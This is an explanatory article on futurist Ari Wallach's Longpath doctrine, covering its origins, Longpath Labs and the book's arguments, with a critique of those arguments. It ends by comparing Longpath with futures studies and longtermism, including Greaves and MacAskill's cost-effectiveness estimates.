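# Ari Wallach's Longpath: the doctrine of becoming great ancestors, from book to PBS series

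## How Longpath began and what it became

Longpath is a way of making decisions that takes many future generations into account. The American futurist Ari Wallach proposed the word in 2013, in an essay for the British edition of WIRED, and later built an organisation, Longpath Labs, around it. He explained the idea at length in *Longpath: Becoming the Great Ancestors Our Future Needs*, which HarperOne published in August 2022. Wallach uses "great ancestor" to mean someone whose choices later generations will have reason to be grateful for. In 2024 he presented parts of Longpath on American public television as host of the six-part PBS series *A Brief History of the Future*.

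Wallach offers Longpath as a cure for short-termism, the habit of giving near-term results too much weight against later ones. Clara Lachman notes in *In Review*, an article on the book for the NATO Association of Canada, that Wallach objects to short-term thinking only when it comes at "the expense of future generations". Some short-term thinking is sensible, as when a surgeon stops a haemorrhage before discussing the patient's diet.

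A futurist studies possible futures, usually for clients who have to plan for them. Wallach is somewhat uncomfortable with the title and prefers "applied futurist". According to Jewish Insider's *Ari Wallach takes JI’s ‘Limited Liability Podcast’ on a trip*, an interview from September 2022, most futurists project current trends forward to predict what is likely, whereas Wallach wants to help people work out what they want to happen.

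Wallach came to Longpath through politics and consulting. Born in Guadalajara in 1974, he grew up in the San Francisco Bay Area and studied peace and conflict at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2008 he co-founded the Great Schlep, a campaign with the comedian Sarah Silverman that rallied young Jewish voters for Barack Obama. That year he also founded Synthesis Corp, a New York consultancy. His official biography, Longpath Labs' *Ari Wallach*, lists CNN, Volkswagen, the US State Department and the UN refugee agency as clients. The TED profile published with his talk *3 ways to plan for the (very) long term* credits him and his team with creating and launching the refugee agency's global innovation lab. He also taught innovation, AI and the future of governance as an adjunct at Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs. Both biographies are promotional, and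 neither describes what the refugee agency's lab achieved.

### The 2013 essay

Complaints about short-termism were already common at elite conferences when Wallach wrote. In *Down with Short Termism; Long Live the Long Term*, Wucker (2013) recalled how often participants at that year's World Economic Forum had held up short-term thinking as the "bogeyman". Mario Monti, then Italy's prime minister, blamed it for the European Union's response to the euro crisis. Christine Lagarde, then head of the International Monetary Fund, asked for longer-term policy.

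Wallach added a name and an image to this familiar complaint. The image contrasts a cathedral with a McMansion, an oversized, hastily built suburban house from the American property boom. Brown (2013) summarised the contrast in *Taking the longpath*, a notice for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. A cathedral's designer dies long before the building is finished, while a McMansion goes from construction through foreclosure to abandonment in less than a generation. Brown illustrated the notice with Peterborough Cathedral in eastern England, which was begun in 1118 and finished in 1237, so nobody who laid the first stones lived to see it completed. People who admire such projects use the term "cathedral thinking" for starting work that one will not live to see finished.

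Wallach then called for a framework for long-term strategy. He wrote that the world lacked one, and that without organising principles nobody could "corral the corporations and capitals of the globe" to deal with its largest problems. He named the framework "Longpath" because the word suggested strategies that were both long-term and directed at a goal. He expected the framework to help leaders of companies and governments weigh "short-term gain and long-term ruin".

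The cathedral example fits that institutional focus better than it fits what came later. A mason in 1118 could work for his wages without unusual concern for the thirteenth century. The abbey that paid him had land and an income, fully expected to outlast him, and could go on hiring masons after his death. On this reading, cathedrals are evidence of durable organisations at least as much as of far-sighted people. They also make medieval planning look more successful than it was, because the projects that ran out of money left no finished cathedrals.

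The essay quickly found a sympathetic audience. On 20 November 2013 Reinventors, a website that ran online discussions, hosted a roundtable with Wallach, the Long Now Foundation's executive director Alexander Rose, Felicia Wong, Nicole Boyer and Peter Leyden. Brown listed practical questions beforehand: how long is long, do better methods exist, and how might anyone "institutionalize this approach in government and business"? In a follow-up, *Reinventors Roundtable on Longpath Thinking*, the Long Now Foundation credited Wallach with coining the term and described how he encouraged consulting clients to imagine where they wanted to be a decade or more ahead.

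### The 2016 talk

Three years later, Wallach made a different case in *Short-termism is killing us*, a talk at the 2016 TEDxMidAtlantic conference. He opened with the night in 1993 when, aged 18, he told a caller not to resuscitate his father. Some years afterwards he read Ernest Becker's *The Denial of Death*, which he paraphrased as the claim that people do everything they can to hide from their own mortality. He told the audience that becoming a futurist had been his way of running from death.

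He then said that clients' planning horizons had shrunk. When he started out, they were happy to discuss the next ten or twenty years, but a chief executive he had met two months before the talk wanted to discuss the next six months. He blamed short-termism for several disasters. In his account, a chief executive declines to buy expensive safety equipment, "so we get the Deepwater Horizon", the oil rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. Congress declines to fund infrastructure, and a motorway bridge over the Mississippi collapses and kills 13 people. He contrasted these with the Panama Canal, the Marshall Plan and women's suffrage, which he presented as proof that Americans had once managed better. He made each causal claim in a sentence or two, with no inquiry or study to support it, so the disasters illustrate what he means by short-termism but do little to show how much harm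 it causes.

Wallach's explanation of why short-termism persists is more substantial. When a levee is broken and a storm is coming, a householder piles up sandbags. They hold until the water recedes, so the householder does the same at the next storm. Wallach calls such measures "sandbag strategies", and they are dangerous because they work. They can get a politician re-elected or help an executive make the quarterly numbers. Repairing the levee would cost money now to prevent a flood that may come under a later administration.

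Wallach's argument was about incentives, and he said he could spend four hours listing ways to change them, beginning with tax policy and insurance. He set the list aside because he believed none of it would happen unless people first changed their "mental models". Longpath had become a "practice" that a person returns to at every major decision. It had three parts: transgenerational thinking, which means considering effects beyond one's own lifetime; futures thinking, which means keeping several possible futures open; and telos thinking, from the Greek for ultimate aim, which means asking "to what end?" and looking for an answer 30 to 100 years away.

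In Wallach's most fully developed example, he and his wife are at a restaurant with three children under seven, and he wants to eat in peace. Handing over an iPhone would be the sandbag. Bringing paper to draw on, or talking to the children, is harder, but it shapes how they will treat their own children, and so on through later generations. The 2013 proposal, as Brown presented it, focused on what corporations could do. Here Wallach focuses on a family at dinner, yet claims effects that reach further into the future.

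TED put a shorter cut of the talk online on 10 April 2017, a date that TheTVDB's *Ari Wallach* (2017) records. The editors removed the opening about Wallach's father and the passage on tax policy and insurance. TED's version has had well over two million views, so most people who know the argument have encountered it without the policy passage, the only place where he concedes that policy could help.

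### Geneva, and the turn inward

In an interview about the book for McKinsey's *Author Talks*, Wallach explained the change by recalling a meeting in Geneva with leaders of the organisations that respond to refugee crises. He kept pressing them to consider how many people climate change might displace over the next ten to thirty years. They agreed that somebody had to, but said they had an emergency to deal with. He asked whether they could spend the end of an eight-hour meeting on the longer term. He said everyone in the room understood what was at stake, but "there just wasn't the space for it".

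At the time, Wallach was advising large companies by day and going to mindfulness workshops at night. The Geneva meeting led him to combine the two. He concluded that leaders' outward work on strategy had to go together with inward work on how they think and relate to other people, and he called the combination a mindset. In practice, it begins with a pause. When a share price drops or a school reports a missed assignment, the first reaction is alarm, and Wallach advises waiting long enough to ask where one wants the decision to lead. He gave no date for the Geneva meeting, but he had combined the two by the time of the 2016 talk.

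The Geneva story could also support a conclusion that Wallach does not draw. By his own account, the people there had foresight and concern but lacked time on the agenda. They probably also lacked staff and money protected from the demands of the current emergency. A planning unit with its own budget would address that problem directly, regardless of how anyone thinks. Wallach would probably reply, as he argued in 2016, that nobody will create the unit until enough people think differently. He may be right, but the Geneva anecdote doesn't show which change has to come first.

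The 2022 book completed the move from institutions to individuals, although Wallach told Jewish Insider that it was "not a self-help book". He described the mindset there as a "social technology", a tool people make to help them adapt, and said he had drawn much of it from Judaism and put it in secular terms. He meant it for what he calls the intertidal, a period of upheaval between an old order and one not yet formed. Lachman retells Wallach's story of being invited to explain to British decision-makers how they could meet their citizens' needs in the twenty-first century, and talking instead about citizens of the twenty-second. Officials were still part of his audience, but he now hoped to reach them as individuals who could learn to think differently.

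### Longpath Labs

TED's profile of Wallach announced that Longpath would launch in the summer of 2017 as a "networked action-tank". The copyright line of the resulting organisation, Longpath Labs, begins in 2018. The FAQ in its *About Longpath* asks whether the organisation is a think tank, a consultancy or a movement, and answers "a little bit of all the above". The staff use "Longpath" as a verb meaning to counter one's instinct for short-termism by making decisions today that let people and ecosystems flourish far into the future. They now emphasise the role of individuals, writing that better futures "won't come from a new app or politician" but will come "from each of us".

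Longpath Labs takes the word "mindset" from the Stanford psychologist Carol Dweck, who distinguished people who think their abilities are fixed from people who think they can develop them. The group also takes from her the useful idea that people can train an outlook. But her distinction concerns people's beliefs about their own talents, so her findings are not evidence that anyone can train a concern for people born in 2150.

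The organisation runs four programmes. The one for individuals is Longpath.Gather, in which groups meet to practise a daily mindfulness routine, discuss difficult issues, and do activities that prompt them to consider their legacies. Longpath Labs' *Programs for Individuals* compares it to CrossFit's group workouts, but with a focus on future generations instead of fitness, and lists weekly online groups and gatherings in four American cities. Newcomers can also start alone, and Longpath Labs' *How Do You Begin to Longpath?* first advises them to meditate regularly.

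Senior leaders in business, government and charities can join the Longpath.Alliance, a membership network that offers access to consultations. The alliance continues Longpath's earlier work on strategy. According to Longpath Labs' *Programs for Organizations*, the staff track 21 "megatrends", including ageing populations and the decline of traditional power structures, and run workshops on how the trends interact. The Partnership on AI, a coalition that once listed Longpath Labs as a non-profit partner, also mentioned long-range strategy consulting in its entry for the organisation.

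Longpath.Research, the programme for scholars, studies "future consciousness". Longpath Labs' *Programs for Academia* defines this as empathy for future generations and the recognition that everyone helps create the future, and points readers to two white papers. The last programme, Longpath.Visions, gathers stories about desirable futures. Longpath Labs' *Programs for Society* describes a joint report with CityLab, a publication about cities, on the next hundred years of urban America. It also describes a roundtable on the far future of feminism with VICE's site Broadly. The roundtable's invited contributors included Roxane Gay and bell hooks.

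This work is based on the theory that community is the most effective way to influence thinking and behaviour. On its home page, *Can We Be Great Ancestors?*, Longpath Labs attributes this strong claim to behavioural and social science but cites no study. The programme descriptions also do not report whether people who join a Gather group make different decisions afterwards, which is the result that would matter most for an organisation so focused on mindset.

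### Recent work

It is hard to tell how active Longpath Labs is today. Its programme descriptions include no event from 2025 or 2026. The megatrends chart has "2019 2020" in its file name, and the feminism roundtable must date from 2021 or earlier, since bell hooks died in December of that year.

Wallach's more visible recent work has come through Futurific Studios, the production company he founded with Kathryn Murdoch. The studio published six graphic novellas with the comics publisher AWA, and the trade site Bleeding Cool reported plans to collect them in a 300-page volume, *The Protopias Collection*, at the end of May 2026. The title adapts "protopia", the writer Kevin Kelly's word for a future that improves step by step without becoming perfect. Explaining his turn to fiction on the TechStuff podcast episode *We've Been Sold a Bad Bill of Goods About the Future*, Wallach argued that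 changing culture through stories is the fastest way to change the systems that govern people's lives. He has also kept up advisory work, and *Ari Wallach*, a biography from the Jewish community IKAR, lists the Bezos Earth Fund's AI for Climate and Nature Grand Challenge among the projects he has advised.

Wallach returned to institutions in a January 2026 essay for a collection on human resilience and AI. In *The task before us is not to outrun AI*, Wallach (2026) asks schools to put critical thinking and lifelong learning first, employers to redesign jobs so that people remain responsible for context and values, and governments to adopt foresight and scenario planning "before harms become entrenched". These are the kind of demands on organisations that the 2013 essay had called for, but he names no law, agency or budget that would carry them out. The main task he sets is still to "outgrow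 our short-termism".

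## The Longpath argument and its three pillars

Wallach's book moves between family stories, neuroscience and history, but a fairly simple argument runs through it. The clearest version is Wallach's own summary of *Longpath* for the Next Big Idea Club, which condenses non-fiction books. He presents five loosely connected "insights" there, and they reduce to four premises:

1. Evolution inclines people to think in the short term, and modern media and incentives make the habit worse.
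2. The present is an intertidal, when choices have unusually large effects on what comes later.
3. People can correct the habit by practising transgenerational empathy, futures thinking and telos.
4. When enough individuals change in this way, society changes too.

If all four hold, people have good reason to start practising now.

### Berries and report cards

In a chapter that Big Think excerpted, Wallach (2022) calls humans "very evolved apes". Someone who came across berries thirty thousand years ago ate as many as possible, because there might be none the next day. Wallach thinks the same instinct now drives people to grab quick rewards at the expense of their future selves and future generations.

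Wallach also uses the idea of presentism, which he takes from his neighbour, the writer Douglas Rushkoff. Presentism is a state of mind in which everything seems to be happening now and the past and future drop out of view. A digital clock shows only the current minute, for example, while an analogue clock shows where the hour falls in the day. School grades are a better example. When Wallach was a boy, his report card came twice a year, and in between his parents concentrated on raising a decent person. Now an app can alert him when a child fails to hand in Spanish homework, and the conversation turns to the homework.

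The school example supports his case better than the berries do, because he also argues that evolution equipped people to plan. In *Ari Wallach: Create Your Ideal Future Using Science-Based Protocols*, an episode of the Huberman Lab podcast, he told the Stanford neurobiologist Andrew Huberman that people 150,000 years ago planned hunts by imagining different scenarios, and worked out where to move the clan before winter. He thinks this "mental time travel" helped make the species dominant. Both stories can be true, but if evolution equipped people to gorge and also to plan, it can't explain why they now gorge so much, and the main explanation has to be their surroundings.

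Wallach partly accepts this. He writes that the problems arise when people build incentives that carry short-termism into daily life. In the book's version of his sandbag story, a family buys a lovely house on a floodplain, and he asks in passing why anyone allowed the development there. That is a question about planning rules, which the family could not change by meditating.

### Is this an intertidal?

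Wallach takes the word "intertidal" from the strip of shore that is under water for part of the day and dry for the rest. He applies it to periods in history, including the Agricultural Revolution, the Middle Ages, the Scientific Revolution, the Enlightenment and the Industrial Age. He expects an intertidal when trust in institutions falls at the same time as large-scale migration to cities, climate change or rapid technological advance, and he sees all of these today. Such periods can turn out well or badly, and he worries that frightened people will look for a strongman instead of asking what they want the world to look like afterwards.

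The durations Wallach gives don't fit his examples. He says that most intertidals last between 20 and 60 years, and that the present one will probably last 10 to 15. Farming took thousands of years to develop and spread. The Middle Ages lasted about a thousand years, and Wallach counts them as both an intertidal and the bad result of an earlier one, the fall of Rome. Even the Industrial Revolution, which comes closest, took about 80 years in Britain by the usual dating of 1760 to 1840. He doesn't explain how he arrived at 10 to 15 years for the present one.

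The length matters because the argument's urgency depends on it. If the window closes in the 2030s, readers have a strong reason to act this year, but if it stays open for three centuries, their decade is no more special than the next. The warning signs do little to show that the present is special, since they appear so often. A resident of Manchester in the 1840s could have pointed to the railways, the crowds arriving to work in the mills, and the Chartists, who had lost patience with Parliament.

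Wallach also says that people now know they are in an intertidal "for the first time in human history", but people have thought so before. Around 1930 the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci wrote in prison that the crisis of his day was that "the old is dying and the new cannot be born". In a poem of 1855, Matthew Arnold described himself as wandering between two worlds, "one dead, the other powerless to be born".

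Wallach's argument would lose little if he dropped the claim to be first. He has a harder time showing that the present matters more than other times. In his McKinsey interview he cites the Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert on the illusion of living at the end of history, and says that humanity is probably on "page one or two" of its novel. If so, many upheavals are still to come, and nobody can yet say how this one compares. But people in quiet centuries have descendants too, so there is a case for considering them even without the intertidal, though a less urgent one.

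### Empathy across generations

Wallach most wants to remove the obstacle he calls lifespan bias, which means judging a life and its choices only within the span from one's own birth to death. In Einhorn Collaborative's *Through the Prism with Ari Wallach and Longpath Labs*, he proposes that people see themselves as "links in a longer Chain of Being" rather than isolated units.

Transgenerational empathy is the pillar that most directly addresses this bias. It has three parts, and on the Huberman Lab podcast Wallach insists that people begin with empathy for themselves. He was 18 when he learned that his father had advanced cancer, and he spent part of his father's last four months working at a summer camp. He blamed himself for years, until he accepted that he had done what he was capable of at 18. He says that such self-compassion doesn't excuse bad behaviour, but that people who lack it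 find it very difficult to empathise with anyone in the past or future.

Empathy with the past means understanding the circumstances in which earlier people acted, including people who did terrible things. Wallach tells of a woman collecting soil from the site of a lynching for a remembrance project connected with the Equal Justice Initiative. She was frightened when a large white man pulled up and asked what she was doing. After reading her flyer, he helped her dig, in tears, because he feared his great-grandfather had taken part in the killing. Wallach argues that people who face what they have inherited can decide which parts to pass on. He calls the habits and feelings that families hand down "emotional heirlooms".

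Empathy with the future is the hardest part, because future people don't exist yet. When Wallach asks people what they want for their great-grandchildren in the 2080s, they tend to list things like shelter and healthcare. He then asks how they want those great-grandchildren to feel, a question he learned from the New York University psychologist Yaacov Trope. He thinks the feeling will pull people towards action in a way that a list can't. He compares the feeling to a kedge anchor, which sailors drop some distance away and then haul the ship towards.

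Longpath Labs defines the same pillar differently, as "a commitment to acting in the interest of coming generations". A commitment is a more reliable basis for action than a feeling. A pension trustee can protect people she will never meet because the law and her job require it, whether or not she can picture them. Feelings also favour the familiar. Someone who vividly imagines his own great-grandchildren may want to leave them a large inheritance and a house on high ground, neither of which helps other people's great-grandchildren.

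### Many futures and one purpose

Futures thinking begins with questioning the official future, the unexamined assumptions a group shares about what will happen. A reader's chapter summary of *Longpath* on Goodreads describes one of the book's better examples, Hogewey, a village near Amsterdam with shops, restaurants and parks for people with Alzheimer's disease. Its founder, Yvonne van Amerongen, rejected the assumption that such people had to live in hospital-like institutions and set out to create a place where they could keep something like an ordinary life.

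Telos supplies a purpose for choosing among the possible futures. Wallach thinks religion gave most people such a purpose for thousands of years, and that many who lost their faith have found nothing to replace it. On the Huberman Lab podcast he says of humanity's ultimate aim, "I'm not going to tell you what that is". Later in the conversation he gives a rough answer, describing a world in which far more people flourish, with the wisdom and kindness now found in a few admired figures. In his summary he suggests the flourishing of the species over the next several thousand years as the aim.

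Few people would object to flourishing, which limits its use in settling an argument. Suppose a government can build a dam that will provide clean electricity for 100 years but will flood a valley where families have lived for three centuries. Supporters and opponents can both appeal to the flourishing of their descendants. An advance reader on NetGalley's *Longpath* page raised a related objection. The reader had expected a discussion of scenarios but found that Wallach instead advised people to rely on personal and societal virtues, and complained of "a disregard for those unintended consequences" that might outweigh the good in a virtuous decision.

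### The exercises

Wallach gives readers many ways to practise. The simplest is to pause before reacting to bad news. Wallach told McKinsey that alarm sets off the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, and that waiting gives the prefrontal cortex, which handles planning, time to respond. He also uses "Longpath" as a mantra. During an argument with his wife, he says the word and asks himself what they are really trying to do.

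Wallach said on the Huberman Lab podcast that he keeps a shelf of family photographs at home, showing his grandparents, his parents, himself and his children, followed by an empty frame for his grandchildren and later generations. He also keeps a picture of himself, digitally aged into his seventies, on his bathroom mirror and looks at it for a few seconds each day. He asks audiences to write themselves a letter to be delivered in five years, and thinks that writing it changes people more than reading it later. He also recommends reading biographies, especially autobiographies, to build empathy with the past.

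Wallach gives his most specific evidence for the aged photograph, an idea he credits to Hal Hershfield, a UCLA researcher on his advisory board. As Wallach tells it, Hershfield scanned people's brains and found that thinking about themselves in ten years activated the same region as thinking about Matt Damon or Natalie Portman. Some participants then entered a virtual room and saw an older version of themselves in a mirror. About two weeks later, they put more hypothetical money into a retirement account than the others did.

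Even if Wallach has every detail right, this is only evidence that people can become kinder to their elderly selves. He says the photograph also persuades him to floss. Retirement savings, healthy gums and a letter due in five years all fall within one's own lifetime, the period to which lifespan bias confines attention. The empty frame does direct attention beyond it, but Wallach offers no comparable experiment for the frame. Someone could do most of these exercises faithfully for decades without ever making a sacrifice for anyone born after 2100.

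### Speaking for people not yet born

Better evidence comes from Future Design, a Japanese approach in which researchers ask people to take the part of future generations. The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo has led much of the work. In a laboratory experiment that Yoshio Kamijo, Saijo and colleagues published in 2017, groups of three chose between a sustainable option, which paid them less but preserved what the next group could earn, and one that paid them more but left the next group worse off. In some groups, one member had the job of negotiating on behalf of those who would come later. Sixty per cent of the groups with a negotiator chose the sustainable option, compared with 28 per cent of those without one.

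That is a large difference, although the stakes were small and the experiment was short. It supports Wallach's belief that taking a future person's point of view can change a decision. But giving the negotiators a role was enough to change what the groups chose, without months spent cultivating a new mindset.

Wallach makes the Japanese meetings sound more established than they are. He says it is "common" for small towns to choose people to act for future generations when allocating budgets, and that these people wear golden ceremonial robes and can vote. But Future Design has reached only a limited number of municipalities, often with researchers involved. The best-known case is Yahaba, a town in northern Japan that in 2015 began asking some residents to discuss local policy as if they lived in 2060.

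He also overstates the powers of the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, who he says judges the options "whenever there is a major policy decision". The commissioner can embarrass a government but can't veto its plans. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 places the main duty on public bodies, which must take account of the long-term effects of what they do. The commissioner advises them, monitors their progress, and can review their conduct and make recommendations. A public body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it has good reason not to or chooses another way to meet the same goal.

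Another example looks doubtful. According to the reader's summary on Goodreads, Wallach says Amazon leaves an empty chair at board meetings to symbolize posterity, but the empty chair Jeff Bezos made famous represented the customer.

The Welsh and Japanese cases are still among the most useful in Wallach's summary, because both give somebody the job of representing future generations. Longpath Labs suggests creating such roles in government and business. It also proposes naming three unborn generations, holding an annual holiday in their honour, and changing governments' practice of heavily discounting future lives in cost-benefit analysis. The discounting proposal gets less than a sentence, although it could affect very large sums of public money.

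### Fifty thousand descendants

Wallach's final premise is that small personal changes add up. In 2013 he had looked mainly to companies and governments, but he ends his summary of the book by saying that daily behaviour may matter for "thousands of years". He thinks this behaviour spreads as children copy their parents and adults copy one another.

Wallach has three children. He told Huberman that if his descendants go on having about 2.2 children each, he will have roughly 50,000 descendants in 250 years. He believes that the way he treats his wife and children will affect those people more than any building with his name on it.

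The arithmetic doesn't give 50,000. At 25 years per generation, 250 years is ten generations. Three children followed by nine generations at 2.2 children each gives 3 × 2.2⁹, or about 3,600 people in the tenth generation, and about 6,600 across all ten. If everyone had three children, the tenth generation would have 3¹⁰, or 59,049 people, so Wallach may have been thinking of a figure like that. With two children each, it would have 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Marriages between distant cousins would lower all of these numbers, because some people would be counted more than once.

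A bigger problem is that Wallach's descendants will have many other ancestors. Each person in the tenth generation has 1,024 places in the family tree at Wallach's level, and he normally fills one. If every ancestor counts equally, his total share of those 3,600 people equals about three and a half people. If everyone had exactly two children, the total would stay at one person however many centuries passed, because his share in each descendant would shrink as their number grew.

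Wallach could reply that a family may pass on a way of treating strangers intact, since habits don't have to halve in each generation as ancestry does. But he says that his conduct will affect people "30 or 40 generations out", and the habit would have to be passed on each time. If four out of five children kept it in each generation, and nobody picked it up elsewhere, about one in ten descendants would still have it after ten generations and about one in 800 after 30. Four out of five is only an illustration, but Wallach gives no figure of his own.

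To explain how the idea spreads between adults, Wallach relies on social contagion and Susan Blackmore's theory of memes, units of culture that people copy from one another. He estimates that Huberman's listeners and the people around them number 30, 40 or 50 million. The figure covers people who might encounter the idea, whether or not they adopt it. Impatient behavior can also spread by example, as when a parent checks a phone at dinner.

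Some changes need more than good examples. Patient householders can't mend a levee until somebody collects the money and hires engineers. Wallach answers with a lesson he drew from Geneva, that leaders' outward work needs inward work too. That is sensible advice for somebody who already runs an organisation, but it offers less to the barista and the surfing instructor he addresses on the podcast, who may change their outlook completely and still have no say over a flood budget.

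The book does contain one example on the right scale. According to the summary on Goodreads, Aruba brought together 50,000 residents in 2008, which would be about half the population, to discuss the island's future and develop a national sustainability strategy. It would be useful to know how the organisers managed this and whether the strategy changed anything, but the NetGalley reader who had wanted scenarios also noted that Wallach mentions a Caribbean country's effort to involve all its citizens and then "drops the subject".

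### What readers made of the book

AudioFile's brief review, *Longpath by Ari Wallach* (2022), was favourable. The reviewer found Wallach's voice "not commanding" but liked his enthusiasm and called the arguments "thought provoking and entertaining".

Goodreads users were mostly positive as well. Of 317 ratings, 185 were four or five stars and 34 were one or two, for an average of about 3.7. Several of the warmest reviews date from before or around publication and come from accounts with only one review, so they deserve less weight. In 2024, a reader who liked the idea called the book "bland, repetitive, derivative" and said there were plenty of other titles on the subject.

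The advance readers on NetGalley also tended to like the book, though one thought the introduction had the best message and the rest "fails to deliver". Another called it worthwhile but doubted it would "drive a lot of action". The most persuasive praise came from a project director at a government agency, who had seen at work the kind of short-term fixes Wallach describes. That reader found nothing particularly new in the book, but thought people had moved so far from its ideas that those ideas now seemed almost revolutionary.

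## How Longpath relates to futures studies and longtermism

Many of the ideas in *Longpath* come from elsewhere, as a Goodreads reader suggested by calling the book "derivative." Wallach took most of his tools from futures studies, the field that examines possible, probable and preferred futures. His concern for distant generations also brings him close to longtermism, a position in moral philosophy whose supporters draw much larger conclusions from that concern.

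### The official future, the cone and backcasting

Wallach learned about the official future from Nils Gilman, a former scenario planner at Monitor Group and Global Business Network, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Nils Gilman*. Scenario planners write several contrasting accounts of the future so clients can test their plans against each one. Wallach's examples of official-future assumptions are that children will receive a formal education and that politicians will kiss babies. He thinks people cling to such assumptions because keeping every possibility open is tiring.

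Wallach uses what he calls the Voros cone, which looks like an ice-cream cone lying on its side, to show how much the official future leaves out. The tip is the present, and the official future is a single line from the tip to the wide end. The rest of the cone contains the other possible futures.

The Australian foresight scholar Joseph Voros claims less credit for the cone than its name gives him. Voros (2017), in *The Futures Cone, use and history*, traces the drawing to publications from 1990 and 1994, and says he began adapting it in 2000. His version sorts futures into nested classes:

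- The projected future continues the present with no surprises.
- Probable futures follow from current trends.
- Plausible futures fit what people now know about how the world works.
- Possible futures depend on knowledge that nobody has yet, such as how to build a warp drive.
- Preposterous futures are the ones people refuse to entertain.

Preferable futures can lie anywhere in the cone, because one person may want what another finds ridiculous. All these labels are judgements people make today, and they change, as they did for the Moon landing, which once seemed preposterous and is now history.

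*The Futures Cone*, a newsletter essay on Voros's scheme, classes official futures as projected. That is nearly right, but unlike forecasters, who know they are projecting, people who hold an official future have usually stopped noticing that they hold one.

Backcasting, which the Canadian energy researcher John Robinson named in 1982, starts from a desired future and works back to the steps that would lead there. Wallach doesn't use the word in his summary of the book, but his image of a kedge anchor illustrates the method well.

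Suppose a town has to replace its 1,200-pupil secondary school. The official future is another sixty years of 1,200 teenagers in classrooms, and nobody on the council has questioned it. Drawing the cone shows other futures. Births are falling, so a school of 700 is probable. It is plausible that adults who need retraining will one day outnumber the teenagers. Some residents would prefer a building where people of any age can study, and others find that preposterous.

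If the town chooses the shared building, it can backcast from 2060. To have a shared building by then, it would need to convert a wing by about 2045. A cheap conversion would need a second entrance and inner walls that don't hold up the roof, so the council has to put both in the architect's brief this year.

The council still doesn't know whether they are worth the money. Say they cost an extra $2 million now and would save $10 million on the conversion. Ignoring interest, they pay for themselves if the chance of converting is above 20 per cent. Wallach, who is less interested in prediction, offers no way to estimate that chance. Many scenario planners also avoid probabilities, because clients tend to prepare for the likeliest scenario and forget the others. That makes sense early in a discussion, but a council about to sign a contract needs at least a rough estimate of the chance.

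Wallach's main addition to futures studies is to count the preferences of future generations. In an ordinary workshop on the future of a school, the preferable future is whatever the participants prefer. With transgenerational empathy, participants also consider the people who will use the school after they themselves have died.

### Good ancestors before great ones

Jonas Salk, who developed the first effective polio vaccine, used to ask whether we are being good ancestors. The philosopher Roman Krznaric built *The Good Ancestor* (2020) around that question, two years before Wallach's book. He covers many of the same topics as Wallach, including cathedral thinking and Japan's Future Design, but gives more space to political remedies such as citizens' assemblies and lawsuits on behalf of future generations. By December 2022 there were enough books on the subject for Christman, in *Book Tour*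 (2022), to review Krznaric alongside two other authors under the heading "On Being a Good Ancestor".

Salk is an awkward example for Wallach, who expects to affect the future mainly through his family. American polio cases fell from about 58,000 in 1952 to under 6,000 in 1957, two years after the vaccine came into use. The vaccine mostly helped strangers, and its effect had little to do with how Salk treated his three sons.

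### The longtermist argument

Wallach's *Longpath* went on sale in the United States on 16 August 2022, the same day as William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, the book that brought longtermism to a wide audience. The British hardback of *Longpath* followed on 29 September.

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. In its strong form, effects on the far future are the most important feature of what people do today. The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill defend the strong form in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), where the far future begins roughly a century from now. Their main argument has four premises:

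1. The expected number of future lives is vast.
2. Humanity could soon enter a state that would last for an extremely long time, such as extinction or permanent rule by a hostile AI, and some such states are far worse than others.
3. People can change the chances of these outcomes at an affordable cost.
4. A benefit matters equally whenever it comes, and an action's value is the total of its possible benefits, each weighted by its probability.

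If these premises hold, the best ways of helping the far future do much more expected good than the best ways of helping people now. The second premise addresses the natural doubt that present actions have lasting effects, since most effects fade but extinction is permanent.

Greaves and MacAskill use malaria nets, which save a life for about $4,000, as their benchmark for near-term good. They then estimate the lives saved, or equivalent good done, per $100 for three sizes of the future. The smallest assumes that humanity never leaves Earth and that digital minds never exist.

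| Use of $100 | 10¹⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10²⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preventing pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Making advanced AI safe | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

On the smallest estimate of the future's size, only AI safety does more good per dollar than bed nets, and its figure has the weakest support. Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion would avert one in a hundred such catastrophes, but they acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence. They list these cost-effectiveness numbers among the weakest points of their case. They also concede that the argument would fail if later welfare counted even modestly less than present welfare.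 Longpath Labs agrees with them in objecting to heavy discounting of future lives.

### Where Longpath differs

Wallach doesn't mention longtermism in his summary of *Longpath*, so this comparison relies on what each side says about its own view. (The Wallach behind a Carnegie Council critique of longtermism is Wendell Wallach, a technology ethicist.) Both sides compare history to a novel that has barely begun. MacAskill's case, as quoted by Kirkus Reviews, is that "Future people count", there could be a lot of them, and we can improve their lives. Wallach would accept all three claims, but his argument hardly relies on how many future people there could be, whereas strong longtermism depends on it.

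The two views also differ in which people they include and how far ahead they look. Wallach asks for empathy with the dead as well as the unborn, and he usually looks ahead centuries or a few thousand years. Greaves and MacAskill leave the dead out of their calculation because nobody can benefit them, but they consider populations spread across the galaxy, possibly made up of digital minds, over trillions of years.

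Unlike Wallach, longtermists usually add up happiness across lives. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a critical review of MacAskill's book, describes a world of 100 people with 100 units of happiness each. Doubling everyone's happiness raises the total from 10,000 to 20,000. If only the total matters, adding another 100 people with 100 units each is just as good. Many readers will find that conclusion strange, and nothing in Longpath commits Wallach to it.

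Longtermists also give extinction so much importance because they add up future lives. With 10¹⁴ lives to come, cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives. Wallach gives extinction no special priority, and MacAskill has since moved some way towards his position. The *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* quotes his estimate that raising the value of a surviving future from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing every risk to survival. This holds if the chance of survival is 80 per cent, since 0.8 × 12.5 and 1 × 10 both equal 10. MacAskill admits that it is much less clear how anyone would bring about the improvement.

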